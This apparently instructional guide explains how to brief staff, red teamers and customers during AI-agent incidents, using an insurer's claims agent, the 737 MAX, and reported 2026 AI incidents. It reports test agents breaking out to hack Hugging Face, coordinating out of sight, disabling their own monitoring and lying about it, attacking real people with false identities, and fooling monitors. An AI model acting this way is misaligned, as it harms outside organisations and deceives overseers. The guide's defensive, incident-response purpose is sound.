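The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down in normal flight.

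Most pilots who already flew the 737 moved to the MAX after a short computer course, with no time in a simulator. Neither the course nor their manual explained MCAS. On 28 October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air MAX gave false readings, and the crew regained control by switching off the motor that moves the stabilizer. They recorded some of the warnings in the aircraft's log, but did not mention the stabilizer or the switches. The next morning another crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft without this information. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

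Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November, and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), issued an emergency order a day later, according to the aviation news service AIN (2018). The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2018) identified the trigger as a falsely high reading from one sensor and warned that the aircraft could lose a lot of height and hit the ground. Airlines had three days to add a procedure to their flight manuals telling pilots who saw certain symptoms to treat the problem as a "runaway stabilizer" and switch off the stabilizer motor. The version published in December, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), put the cost at one hour's work per aircraft, or $3,825 for all 45 in the United States.

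The FAA did not mention MCAS, which operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. Flaps are panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing. During the fatal Lion Air flight, the nose-down movements stopped when the crew extended the flaps and began again when they retracted them. A pilot who knew how MCAS worked could have seen the connection. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, and the pilots' union at American Airlines told its members that this was the first description they had seen.

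Boeing left MCAS out of the manual and the training. In 2016 one of its technical pilots asked the FAA to agree to the removal because MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and would operate only far outside normal flight. Boeing also assumed that pilots would not need to know the cause of a malfunction because they would recognise it as a runaway stabilizer, for which they already had a procedure. The *Wall Street Journal* quoted a Boeing official as saying that the company had not wanted to overwhelm average pilots with information. Boeing's chief executive denied that the company had intentionally withheld anything.

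Money mattered too. A US House committee found 2013 minutes in which Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and more training. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of them, and a jury acquitted him.

On 10 March 2019 the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, killing 157 people. The crew had switched off the motor, as the FAA's procedure required, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabilizer by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

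The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found later that year that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to the stabilizer's movement without the alarms that a failed sensor also sets off. Real crews faced all of these at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Indonesian investigators concluded that the lack of guidance on MCAS had made it harder for crews to respond, and that the incomplete log entry had left the last Lion Air crew without useful information. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS and criticised Boeing's training. The NTSB objected that they had paid too little attention to the crew's actions, such as leaving the engines at high thrust.

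By March 2019 any 737 pilot could have read about MCAS in a newspaper, so an explanation would not necessarily have prevented the second crash. The aircraft needed repair. The FAA had called its directive an interim measure, and in December 2018 its analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a permanent fix. The FAA replaced the directive in 2020, and the new version of *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* required new flight control software as well as new and revised crew procedures.

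The insurer's procedure has a similar gap. Suppose the agent calculates each payment from the clause it cites. A handler who knows only that the cited clauses may be wrong might correct the clause in the letter but still approve a payment based on the wrong one. Adding one sentence to the briefing to say that payments are calculated from the cited clauses would prevent this and give fraudsters little they could use.

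### Warnings that went no further

Staff also need to know what their colleagues have already seen. In the spring and summer of 2026, groups of agents began to cheat during OpenAI's tests of its models' cybersecurity skills. They coordinated through an improvised message board, reached the internet without permission and broke into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reported in August that OpenAI's staff had not noticed for weeks.

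Some of them had, according to the technical report OpenAI published later that month with *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The sequence below combines accounts from *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), and Fortune (2026).

| 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
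|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | Let the work continue |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board | Decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | The message board had an outage | Opened a security incident |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
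| 19–20 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Found evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the Hugging Face attack |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, concluded from the technical report that the team in May had not escalated its observation. If so, the staff on call on 27 June may not have known about it. Agents leaving each other notes during a test might look harmless to someone who doesn't know that colleagues saw agents on the internet a month earlier. In Kumakaw's slides, the incident lead is responsible for finding such gaps and connecting the separate teams.

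OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hindsight makes the signals look clearer than they were, and the public accounts don't show how many similar alerts had been false alarms. But staff had another chance after they discovered an escape and cleaned up the affected system. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the agents got out again two days later, and nobody noticed. Briefings should therefore continue after a cleanup. Microsoft recommends continuing to monitor for a period after each repair, because an AI system that passes one test may fail the next.

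Two OpenAI employees had also warned top executives about monitoring in general, the *New York Times* reported in September. They sent emails months before the Hugging Face attack because they worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the passage quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed. They spoke anonymously, but the reporters had seen the messages.

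These employees did raise their concerns, so it would not have been enough to make doing so "psychologically safe", as Microsoft wants organisations to do. Someone also has to record each warning, decide what to do about it and tell the person who raised it what was decided. At the insurer, the incident page could list every handler's report with the time, the decision and who made it. The handler on the next shift could then see that a colleague had already reported the same odd payment.

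OpenAI has since promised faster warnings, with staff alerted to problems within 30 minutes, according to CyberScoop. The insurer's agent would take more than 400 actions in that time, so its handlers should hold anything that looks wrong without waiting for an alert.

### Why staff should not rely on the system's own account

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened their own monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that both had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told its user that it had not removed the monitor. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that the incidents happened during internal coding work and that OpenAI did not rate them among its most severe.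 OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent in completing their tasks, but it had no "satisfying explanation".

Whether an agent is lying or has lost track of its own work, its answer can be wrong and will probably be fluent and confident, so the handlers don't need to settle which it is. The poor notice's claim that the agent "has confirmed that all payments are correct" is therefore worse than no information about payments, because it gives handlers a reason to stop checking. They should check records the agent cannot edit, such as the bank's list of payments.

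Simpler machines have misled operators in a similar way. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control panel light went out after the system signalled a valve to close, but the valve had stuck open. Operators took the unlit light to mean that the valve was shut, and the reactor lost cooling water for more than two hours. An agent that reports "payment cancelled" may likewise have sent the request without checking whether the bank acted on it.

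Staff should also use the pause button instead of typing "stop" to the agent, because an agent may misread a typed instruction, as the October agents misread theirs. The button should cut the agent's access to mail and payments through software that the agent does not control. If the monitor raises no flags, that is only weak evidence that all is well, because an agent might disable it. The insurer's engineers could send the monitor a letter with a known error every hour and check that a flag reaches the handlers.

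It may be impossible to avoid using AI help. Jackson and Ford describe how three outside researchers had six days to examine more than a thousand long transcripts and over a million message-board entries from the OpenAI incident. The researchers relied heavily on an OpenAI model that had taken part in the activity. If the insurer's engineers use a model to summarise the day's logs, they should choose a different one from the agent's if they can. They should also compare a sample of the summary with the original records and tell staff which findings a person has checked.

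### The updates at one hour and four hours

By noon the handlers have checked enough letters to show a pattern. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, sorts claims about that incident into four groups: confirmed, assessed, unknown and corrected. These work well in staff messages, though "we know" and "we suspect" are plainer than "confirmed" and "assessed". The insurer's update after one hour might read:

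> 12:00: Keep holding letters, and when you hold one, hold the payment on the same claim too. The agent works out each payment from the clause it cites, so a wrong clause can mean a wrong amount. We know that nine of the 120 letters you have checked since 11:15 cited the wrong clause, and that all nine were among the 60 about home insurance. We suspect the 09:00 model update, because the extra flags began after it, and the developer is investigating. We don't know whether letters from before 09:00 are wrong too, or how many wrong letters we have already posted. You can still pause the agent yourself. One of you did at 11:40, and pausing was the right decision even though it was a false alarm. We will post the next update on this page at 13:00. Helen Marsh is in charge. Call 4100 with questions.

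The new instruction comes first because a busy handler may read no further. The reason payments now matter comes next. The message also mentions the false alarm because handlers will judge the promise in the first notice by what happened to the colleague who relied on it.

Three hours later, the commander has to withdraw the suspicion about the update:

> **15:00 correction:** The 09:00 model update we suspected at 12:00 is probably not the cause. The developer put yesterday's model back at 13:10, but 7 of the 50 home insurance letters written since then still cite the wrong clause. We have also found two wrong letters from 08:50, before the update. We now suspect our own policy library, which the agent reads and which we changed at 08:40, but we have not confirmed this. **Keep holding home insurance letters and payments.** You can post other letters again after your normal checks. We checked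 300 of them and found no wrong clauses. If you find a wrong letter that has already gone out, send the claim number to 4100. Please don't write to the customer yourself, as we will contact everyone affected. Tom Adeyemi takes over from Helen Marsh at 17:00 and will brief the evening shift in person. We will post the next update on this page at 17:00.

The correction repeats the earlier statement because some handlers will remember it. If the commander had quietly changed "update" to "policy library", a handler who heard that the developer had restored yesterday's model could reasonably have concluded that the problem was over. The figures also show handlers why the commander's view changed. The error rate in the home insurance letters they checked was 15% before the model was restored and 14% afterwards, which is no real improvement.

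The handover needs its own line in the briefing because information often gets lost between shifts, as it did with Lion Air's log and before the Hawaii missile drill. In site reliability practice, the outgoing incident commander hands over explicitly and does not leave until the new commander accepts. Microsoft recommends scheduled breaks and structured handovers in long incidents, because exhausted people make worse judgements.

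### How briefings go wrong

Messages sent through several channels often conflict. By mid-afternoon, one handler may be following the 11:15 email, another a chat message, and a third something a team leader said at lunch. The insurer can avoid this by keeping the current instructions on one page and using email and chat only to link to it. The agent should not have permission to edit that page. Team leaders can still explain the instructions aloud, but they should send any exceptions to the commander, who can add them to the page.

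Legal review can delay a safety instruction until it is too late to help. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than 60 people involved in responding to data breaches. Lawyers often directed the investigations so that the findings would stay confidential in a later lawsuit. Some told investigators not to put recommendations in writing, or restricted reports so tightly that the company's own technical staff could not learn from them.

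The lawyers are right to worry that a claimant's lawyer may one day read the 11:15 notice aloud in court, and that a mistaken admission about the cause could be expensive. This is another reason to separate observation from interpretation, because "Three letters cite the wrong clause" will be true whatever the investigation finds. The insurer's lawyers could approve a template in advance and let the commander send instructions to hold, check or pause without further review. During the incident, they could then concentrate on reviewing statements about causes and liability.

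An early guess can also become the official explanation, partly because it affects where people look. If the commander had told handlers at 11:15 that the update was to blame, they would probably have checked only letters written after 09:00. Every error they found would then have come after the update and seemed to confirm the guess. The noon message instead listed earlier letters as an open question, so somebody checked them and found the two from 08:50.

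An early understanding of an incident can be badly wrong. When OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face after the attack, it did so as a customer whose data might be at risk. Three days later, it found evidence that its own agents were the attackers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers, wrote that their understanding of the events had "shifted greatly" near the end, when they received a much more complete dataset.

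A commander can guard against this by asking what evidence would disprove the current theory and assigning someone to look for it, preferably someone who has just arrived. At Three Mile Island, a supervisor who arrived more than two hours after the accident began suspected the stuck valve and had a backup valve closed. The people already in the control room had been working from a different explanation since four in the morning.

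### Drills that test understanding

A commander who asks "Is that clear?" will usually hear "yes". Pilots and air traffic controllers use a better method, in which the pilot repeats an instruction and the controller corrects any mistake. During an incident, the commander can send a notice, then telephone two handlers and ask what they will do with the next letter. If one plans to check only flagged letters, the commander learns within minutes that the notice needs rewriting.

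A drill can test this more thoroughly. The insurer could set up a copy of its claims system that cannot send real letters or payments, and give the communications lead ten minutes to write a notice about an invented failure. The handlers would read it and then work through a dozen claims, some with planted errors. Their decisions would show whether they held the right letters. Afterwards they would answer four questions without looking back at the notice:

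- What caused the problem?
- What can you stop without asking anyone?
- How would you find out whether a payment has gone out?
- When is the next update?

If the notice did not give a cause, the first question tests whether handlers wrongly inferred one. If 8 of 20 handlers answer "the model update" after reading that the update "may or may not be connected", the wording has failed. The communications lead should try putting "We don't know the cause" in its own sentence, then test the new version on people who have not seen the first. The insurer could also compare two versions of a notice by giving each to half of the handlers.

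A good result in a small drill is limited evidence that staff understand the notice. If all 20 handlers answer correctly, as many as 14% of staff could still misunderstand it, because at that rate a random group of 20 would have about a 5% chance of including none of them. In a large claims department, many people would then post letters they should hold. The insurer should repeat the test with other shifts, especially with new staff and people who work from home.

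Google's site reliability engineers rehearse with a game called "Wheel of Misfortune", in which one engineer describes the symptoms of a past outage and a colleague talks through what to do. The insurer could play it with the OpenAI cases. In one round, the agent might tell the handler it has cancelled a payment when the bank's record shows the money has gone. In another, a handler might report a strange letter to a team leader, and the players would check whether the report reached the next shift. Microsoft advises rehearsing unfamiliar scenarios too, since a team that practises only past failures may learn to expect them.

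A drill can also cause an incident, as the Hawaii false alarm showed. The insurer should tell every supervisor on duty about the drill beforehand and put "drill" in the subject line of each message.

The most useful measurement may be how long handlers take to press Pause. If they recognise a dangerous payment within a minute but spend five more minutes looking for a manager, they understood the notice but do not believe it. The insurer should then find out what happened to the last person who stopped the agent.

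## Briefing red teamers and outside evaluators

A drill labeled "drill" in its subject line shows whether handlers understand a notice, but not whether they would spot a bad letter on an ordinary day, because people read more carefully when they know about a test. To find that out, the insurer could hire red teamers to plant 20 faulty claims without telling the handlers. If the handlers caught 18 in an announced test and 9 in a secret one, the secret test would be the better guide to how many of a fraudster's claims they would catch.

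Testers sometimes work without information too. A red teamer who gets no documents about the monitor has to look for its weaknesses from outside, as a fraudster would. This takes longer and may miss faults an engineer could have pointed out. An evaluator who compares two models without knowing which is newer cannot favour the new one. Developers also try to stop models from recognising tests, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

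The people running a test can withhold some details and still disclose whether an action will affect real people. A red teamer can work without knowing the monitor's design, but can't judge when to stop without knowing whether the agent's payments are real.

### Secret tests and who must know about them

European banks run secret tests on their live systems under TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank published in 2018 and updated in 2025. EU law now requires some financial firms, chosen by their regulators, to run tests of this kind. A red team imitates likely attackers for at least 12 weeks, and the bank's defenders do not know about the test.

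A small "control team" inside the bank does know about the test. It agrees on the scope and the risks with the testers in writing, and a test manager from the supervising authority follows the work. The control team needs members senior enough to hear about a serious alarm before anyone calls the police or shuts down a payment system. If the defenders detect something, the control team can ask the testers whether they caused it. It can also suspend the test if real damage is threatened. Afterwards the defenders learn about the test and go through it with the red team step by step.

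The insurer's control team could consist of its head of security, a claims manager and the incident desk's supervisors. The testers would log the number and submission time of each test claim. When a handler reports a strange claim, a supervisor checks the log for its number. If the number is missing, the supervisor assumes the claim isn't part of the test and starts the response.

The supervisor has to check the particular claim. Someone who knows only that a test is under way has an innocent explanation for anything odd that happens that week. OpenAI's responders had such an explanation when they let a test continue in June 2026.

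Testers can also get into trouble if the right person isn't told about the test. Iowa's state court administration had hired the security company Coalfire to test its security. Shortly after midnight on 11 September 2019, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn of Coalfire entered the Dallas County courthouse in Adel, Iowa, and an alarm went off. Sheriff's deputies arrived, read the testers' letter of authorisation, telephoned the state's contacts and were satisfied. But nobody had told the sheriff, Chad Leonard, about the test. When he arrived, he said the state could not authorise a break-in at a county building, and he had both men arrested.

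They spent about 20 hours in jail. Prosecutors charged them with burglary, reduced the charge to trespass and dropped it in January 2020. The men sued, and the county settled for $600,000 in January 2026.

The court administration said afterwards that it had not intended or expected a forced entry, so the client and the testers had understood the scope differently. The deputies could use the letter to confirm that the test was genuine, but not that the right people had agreed to it. The patrol deputies' response was worth testing, which was a reason not to tell them in advance, but Leonard could have been told without spoiling the test.

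A test of the insurer's agent might involve the developer's model, the bank's payment system and a garage's mailbox. The insurer can give permission only for its own systems, so it has to ask the developer, the bank and the garage for permission to test theirs.

### Anthropic's tests, July to September 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Irregular, an outside company, built the tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were connected, and even the people running the tests did not realise this.

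Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and said neither company had known about the open connection. Anthropic's July report did not specify who was supposed to close the connection or who was supposed to check it. Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was continuing (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*). Each company may have assumed the other had checked, but neither has said so publicly.

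| 2026 | What Anthropic learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face | Decided to review its own tests |
| 23 July | Claude might have reached the internet in some tests | Stopped all cybersecurity evaluations |
| 24 July | Three incidents had occurred among 141,006 test runs | Continued the review |
| 27 July | Two of the affected organisations had not noticed | Notified Irregular and tried to reach all three organisations |
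| 30 July | | Published its first report |
| August | A fourth incident had occurred in January | Widened the search to 481 million transcripts |
| 31 August | | Announced that cybersecurity evaluations had resumed under new rules |
| 9 September | The wider search had found nothing else as serious | Published a fuller assessment |

Anthropic was right to stop testing on the first day, before it knew whether anyone had suffered harm. Its four-day delay in telling Irregular is harder to defend, although it included a weekend. A company that builds tests for several developers could be running the same faulty setup for another client in the meantime. That risk was plausible, since The Next Web, in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, cited its earlier report of breaches at three laboratories that shared one vendor.

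The first search missed the fourth incident because Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. Anthropic found the missing transcripts while preparing material for METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models. It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Before the incidents, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the tests. The four incidents involved seven runs, and a random 10% sample would miss all seven about half the time.

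Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which models don't act as people intend. It said the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulations. It also found it somewhat reassuring that an unreleased research model had stopped once it identified its target as real. By the end of August, Anthropic described the incidents as an operational failure together with two alignment problems.

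In its September assessment, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Anthropic reran the incidents from chosen points with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, mostly continued when Anthropic strengthened the evidence that the surroundings were real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on Claude's own statements.

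The July report warned that details might change, and publishing early gave other developers a reason to check their own tests. But the report would have been more accurate if it had said that the models described their surroundings as a simulation, and that Anthropic did not know whether they believed it. The 11:15 notice to the claims handlers separates observation from interpretation for the same reason.

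Anthropic now asks its testing partners to give models instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if somebody has left a connection open, which would make the claim false. Human testers need the same instruction because they may be the first to find the connection.

### The UK institute's test

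The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately connected its test to the internet. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks so it could measure everything the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. The evaluators began checking the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real software project. They stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

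AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, which involved seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to press a volunteer to accept its code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The activity began on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. AISI was not monitoring the evaluation in real time and caught the problem through general security monitoring. A short trial might not have revealed it. If 10 runs in 122 go wrong, and the runs are independent, five trial runs will all look normal about 65% of the time.

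Everyone running the test could have known that the agents had internet access, but AISI had not expected agents to use it against real people. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. A briefing should therefore tell evaluators what the agent may do online and when to stop the run, as well as whether the agent has internet access.

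In August, AISI could not tell when the agent had understood that its actions were real. In October, AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that it had replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person. Telling the model this did not lower the rate of attacks.

Anthropic had identified its own Mythos 5 incident on 24 July, the day before the activity at AISI began. Neither Anthropic's July report nor AISI's mentions a warning to AISI before Anthropic published on 30 July. At that point Anthropic thought the main problem was one partner's faulty setup, which would not have seemed relevant to a test that gave the model internet access on purpose. But Anthropic could have sent a short message, without giving a cause, telling everyone testing Mythos 5 without safeguards that the model had attacked real systems during a test and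 asking them to check their logs.

### What to tell a tester

Before a test, each fact about the surroundings should come with the name of whoever checked it and the time. Suppose the insurer's red teamers are about to test a copy of the claims agent, whose letters will go to handlers who don't know about the test. Priya Nair, the head of security, might give them these answers:

| Question | Answer for the red teamers |
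|---|---|
| Is this live or simulated? | The agent is a copy, but real handlers will read its letters. Post and payments are off. I tested both at 08:30. |
| Can the agent reach the internet? | It should not be able to. I checked at 08:40. If you find a connection, do not use it or let the agent use it. |
| Which safeguards are on? | Our monitor is on. The developer's fraud filter is off, with its written permission. |
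| What is in scope? | Test claims 9001 to 9050. Leave all real customers, garages and staff alone. |
| Who else knows? | The claims manager, the incident desk's supervisors and the developer. The handlers do not. |
| Who can stop the test? | Any of you can. Press Pause, then call 4100. |

Anthropic also asks its partners to confirm beforehand that each task has a solution, because agents often look for a way around an impossible one. It wants a live monitor that has the scope and can end a run, and a person needs to give the monitor that scope. When Anthropic tried some of its newer monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, they missed it because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

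During a suspected failure, testers first need to know whether to stop. A red teamer may otherwise take an alarming result for a success and keep going. The insurer could tell them in advance to stop whenever something may have reached a person or system outside the scope, and to continue if the fault stayed inside the copy and they can explain it. A message during the test might read:

> 14:20: Stop every run now, even if it looks normal. The test agent has opened an outside website, which we thought was impossible. We don't know how it got there or whether other runs did the same. Don't delete, restart or repeat anything. Save the transcripts, prompts and network logs, and write down what you saw and when. I will contact the website's owner by 16:00. If your company uses this setup for other clients, tell them to stop too. Call me on 4100 with anything new. The next update is at 15:00.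 Priya Nair

Testers should not repeat a run to see whether the problem recurs. A repeated run could reach the same website again, and the problem may not recur, so the original transcript may be the only evidence of what happened. The message also gives outside testers permission to warn their other clients. Otherwise, a confidentiality agreement could prevent the warning, and those clients could keep running the faulty setup.

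Afterwards, testers should learn what caused the problem, whether it harmed anyone and what will change before the next test. They should also be told if the explanation later changes. A tester who knew only Anthropic's July account would probably close the internet connection and consider the matter settled, and might not test whether the model ignores signs that its surroundings are real.

Evaluators and companies can agree on publication terms more easily before anyone knows the result. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, wrote each company a private report and let the companies approve which non-public evidence it could use. This gave METR access it might not otherwise have had, but a company could hold back evidence that embarrasses it. To reduce this danger, an agreement can let the company remove specified secrets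 but not change the conclusions, and let the evaluator say that the company removed something. The agreement should also set a deadline, as embargoes on software flaws usually do.

### What staff may tell an evaluator

Outside evaluators learn a great deal from a company's employees, who need to know what they may share. This question became a public dispute at OpenAI after it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently.

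OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct by all three but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI did not disclose the specific reasons.

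Korbak said OpenAI had told him in person, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Korbak, Wang and Balesni said in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

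Wang's case concerned access to an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. She then accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes, the letter says. All three denied leaking information about OpenAI's models to the news site *The Information*. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

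The public evidence does not settle who is right. The researchers have given far more detail, but they are describing their own conduct. OpenAI may have evidence about former employees that it cannot publish. In Korbak's case, much depends on whether a clear rule about METR existed when he spoke to the organization. OpenAI could help resolve this by publishing any such rule, without revealing what he said.

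The dismissals could discourage other staff even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong will probably tell METR less. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This guidance would help staff whichever account of the dismissals is correct.

Anthropic settled part of this question in its agreement with METR. The agreement covers an initial eight weeks and gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It also permits employees to share confidential information with METR, so an employee who answers METR's questions can point to written permission.

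OpenAI's practice drew criticism before the dismissals. On 9 September US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, about reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of its agents' failures. Three days later Altman promised outside evaluators access like that of employees. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first evaluators and set out protocols for publication, disputes and discussions with employees.

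Many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees but praises the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

For a smaller test, one page of rules may be enough. The insurer could tell its engineers that they may discuss anything about the claims agent with the named red teamers except customers' medical records. It could add that Priya Nair will answer questions about doubtful cases in writing the same day. It should also promise not to punish honest mistakes that are reported promptly, because an engineer who fears dismissal may hide them.

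### Disturbing material

Testing can also harm the testers. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Sachin Pendse and colleagues (2025) argue that red teamers' mental health is a matter of workplace safety. Unlike content moderators, who review material that somebody else has made, red teamers often have to play an abuser or an extremist and keep up the conversation until the model produces something harmful. Pendse and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from people in other professions with similar demands, such as actors, therapists and conflict photographers. An actor, for example, may have a routine for stepping out of a role after a performance. The paper argues by analogy and does not measure whether these methods work for red teamers.

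Warning people about upsetting material seems to do less than they expect. A 2023 meta-analysis led by Victoria Bridgland found that warnings did not reduce people's distress when they saw the material, and made them more anxious beforehand. In a 2025 study by Bridgland's team at Flinders University, 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary of their social media use for a week. About nine in ten of those who came across a warning said they went on to look at the content, often out of curiosity. People with symptoms of trauma were no more likely than others to avoid it.

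These were not professional testers, and a warning on social media leaves viewers little choice except to look or look away, while one at work can give a tester more options, such as swapping the task, doing it in the morning or asking a colleague to sit in. The insurer's red teamers might read: "Claims 9031 to 9040 include photographs of fatal crashes. You can skip them without giving a reason. The pictures open blurred, and nobody should work on them for more than an hour a day."

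A tester should also know whether the people in the material are real. Someone who reads a transcript in which an agent threatens a stranger may worry about that person for days. If the stranger was invented, the insurer can say so immediately. If the stranger is real, the insurer should tell the tester who is contacting that person and, later, what happened to them.

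## Telling users and customers

A warning helps a policyholder only if they can act on it. They cannot pause the insurer's AI agent or read its logs, and they may not know that an AI agent handled their claim.

A message about an incident protects users only if it helps them take at least one of three actions. They can stop relying on the system if they know which of its answers are in doubt and where else to go. They can recheck what it has already told them if they know the dates affected and what an error looks like. They can also protect an account or their money, perhaps by changing a password or waiting to pay a builder.

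### What a warning should contain

*Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990) reviewed more than 200 studies of warnings about hazards such as floods, storms and chemical leaks. It concluded that a warning should describe the hazard, who is at risk, what those people should do and by when, and that it should name its source. The wording should also be firm about what to do, even if the hazard itself is uncertain. For example, the insurer can write "Don't act on this letter until we write again" before it knows why the letter is wrong.

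Before acting on a warning, most people try to confirm it by looking out of the window, telephoning a relative or turning on the television. Researchers call this milling. On 11 September 2001, many people in the World Trade Center tried to find out what had happened before they started down the stairs. Milling takes time but is sensible, because a warning can be mistaken or fake. In *Milling and Public Warnings* (2018), Michele Wood and colleagues found that people were less inclined to keep searching after a longer message with the recommended contents than after a very short one.

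A claimant who gets an unexpected email about a mistaken letter has good reason to suspect fraud, as CrowdStrike's customers did in 2024. The insurer can help the claimant check the email quickly by putting the same text on its website and referring to a telephone number the claimant already has. The staff who answer that number need to read the notice first, because if they have never heard of the problem, the caller will reasonably conclude that the email was fake.

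### Panic and false alarms

Managers sometimes delay a warning because they expect the public to panic. Sociologists have looked for mass panic in disasters since the 1950s and found it rare. NIST's investigators estimated that more than 99% of the people below the impact floors in the World Trade Center towers got out.

People can overreact without panicking, though. Two days after the Three Mile Island accident began, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles of the plant to leave. That advice covered a few thousand people, but about 144,000 within 15 miles left. They had heard days of conflicting statements from the company and officials, so leaving was a reasonable precaution. An insurer that announces "a problem with some letters" should likewise expect calls from thousands of policyholders whose letters are fine.

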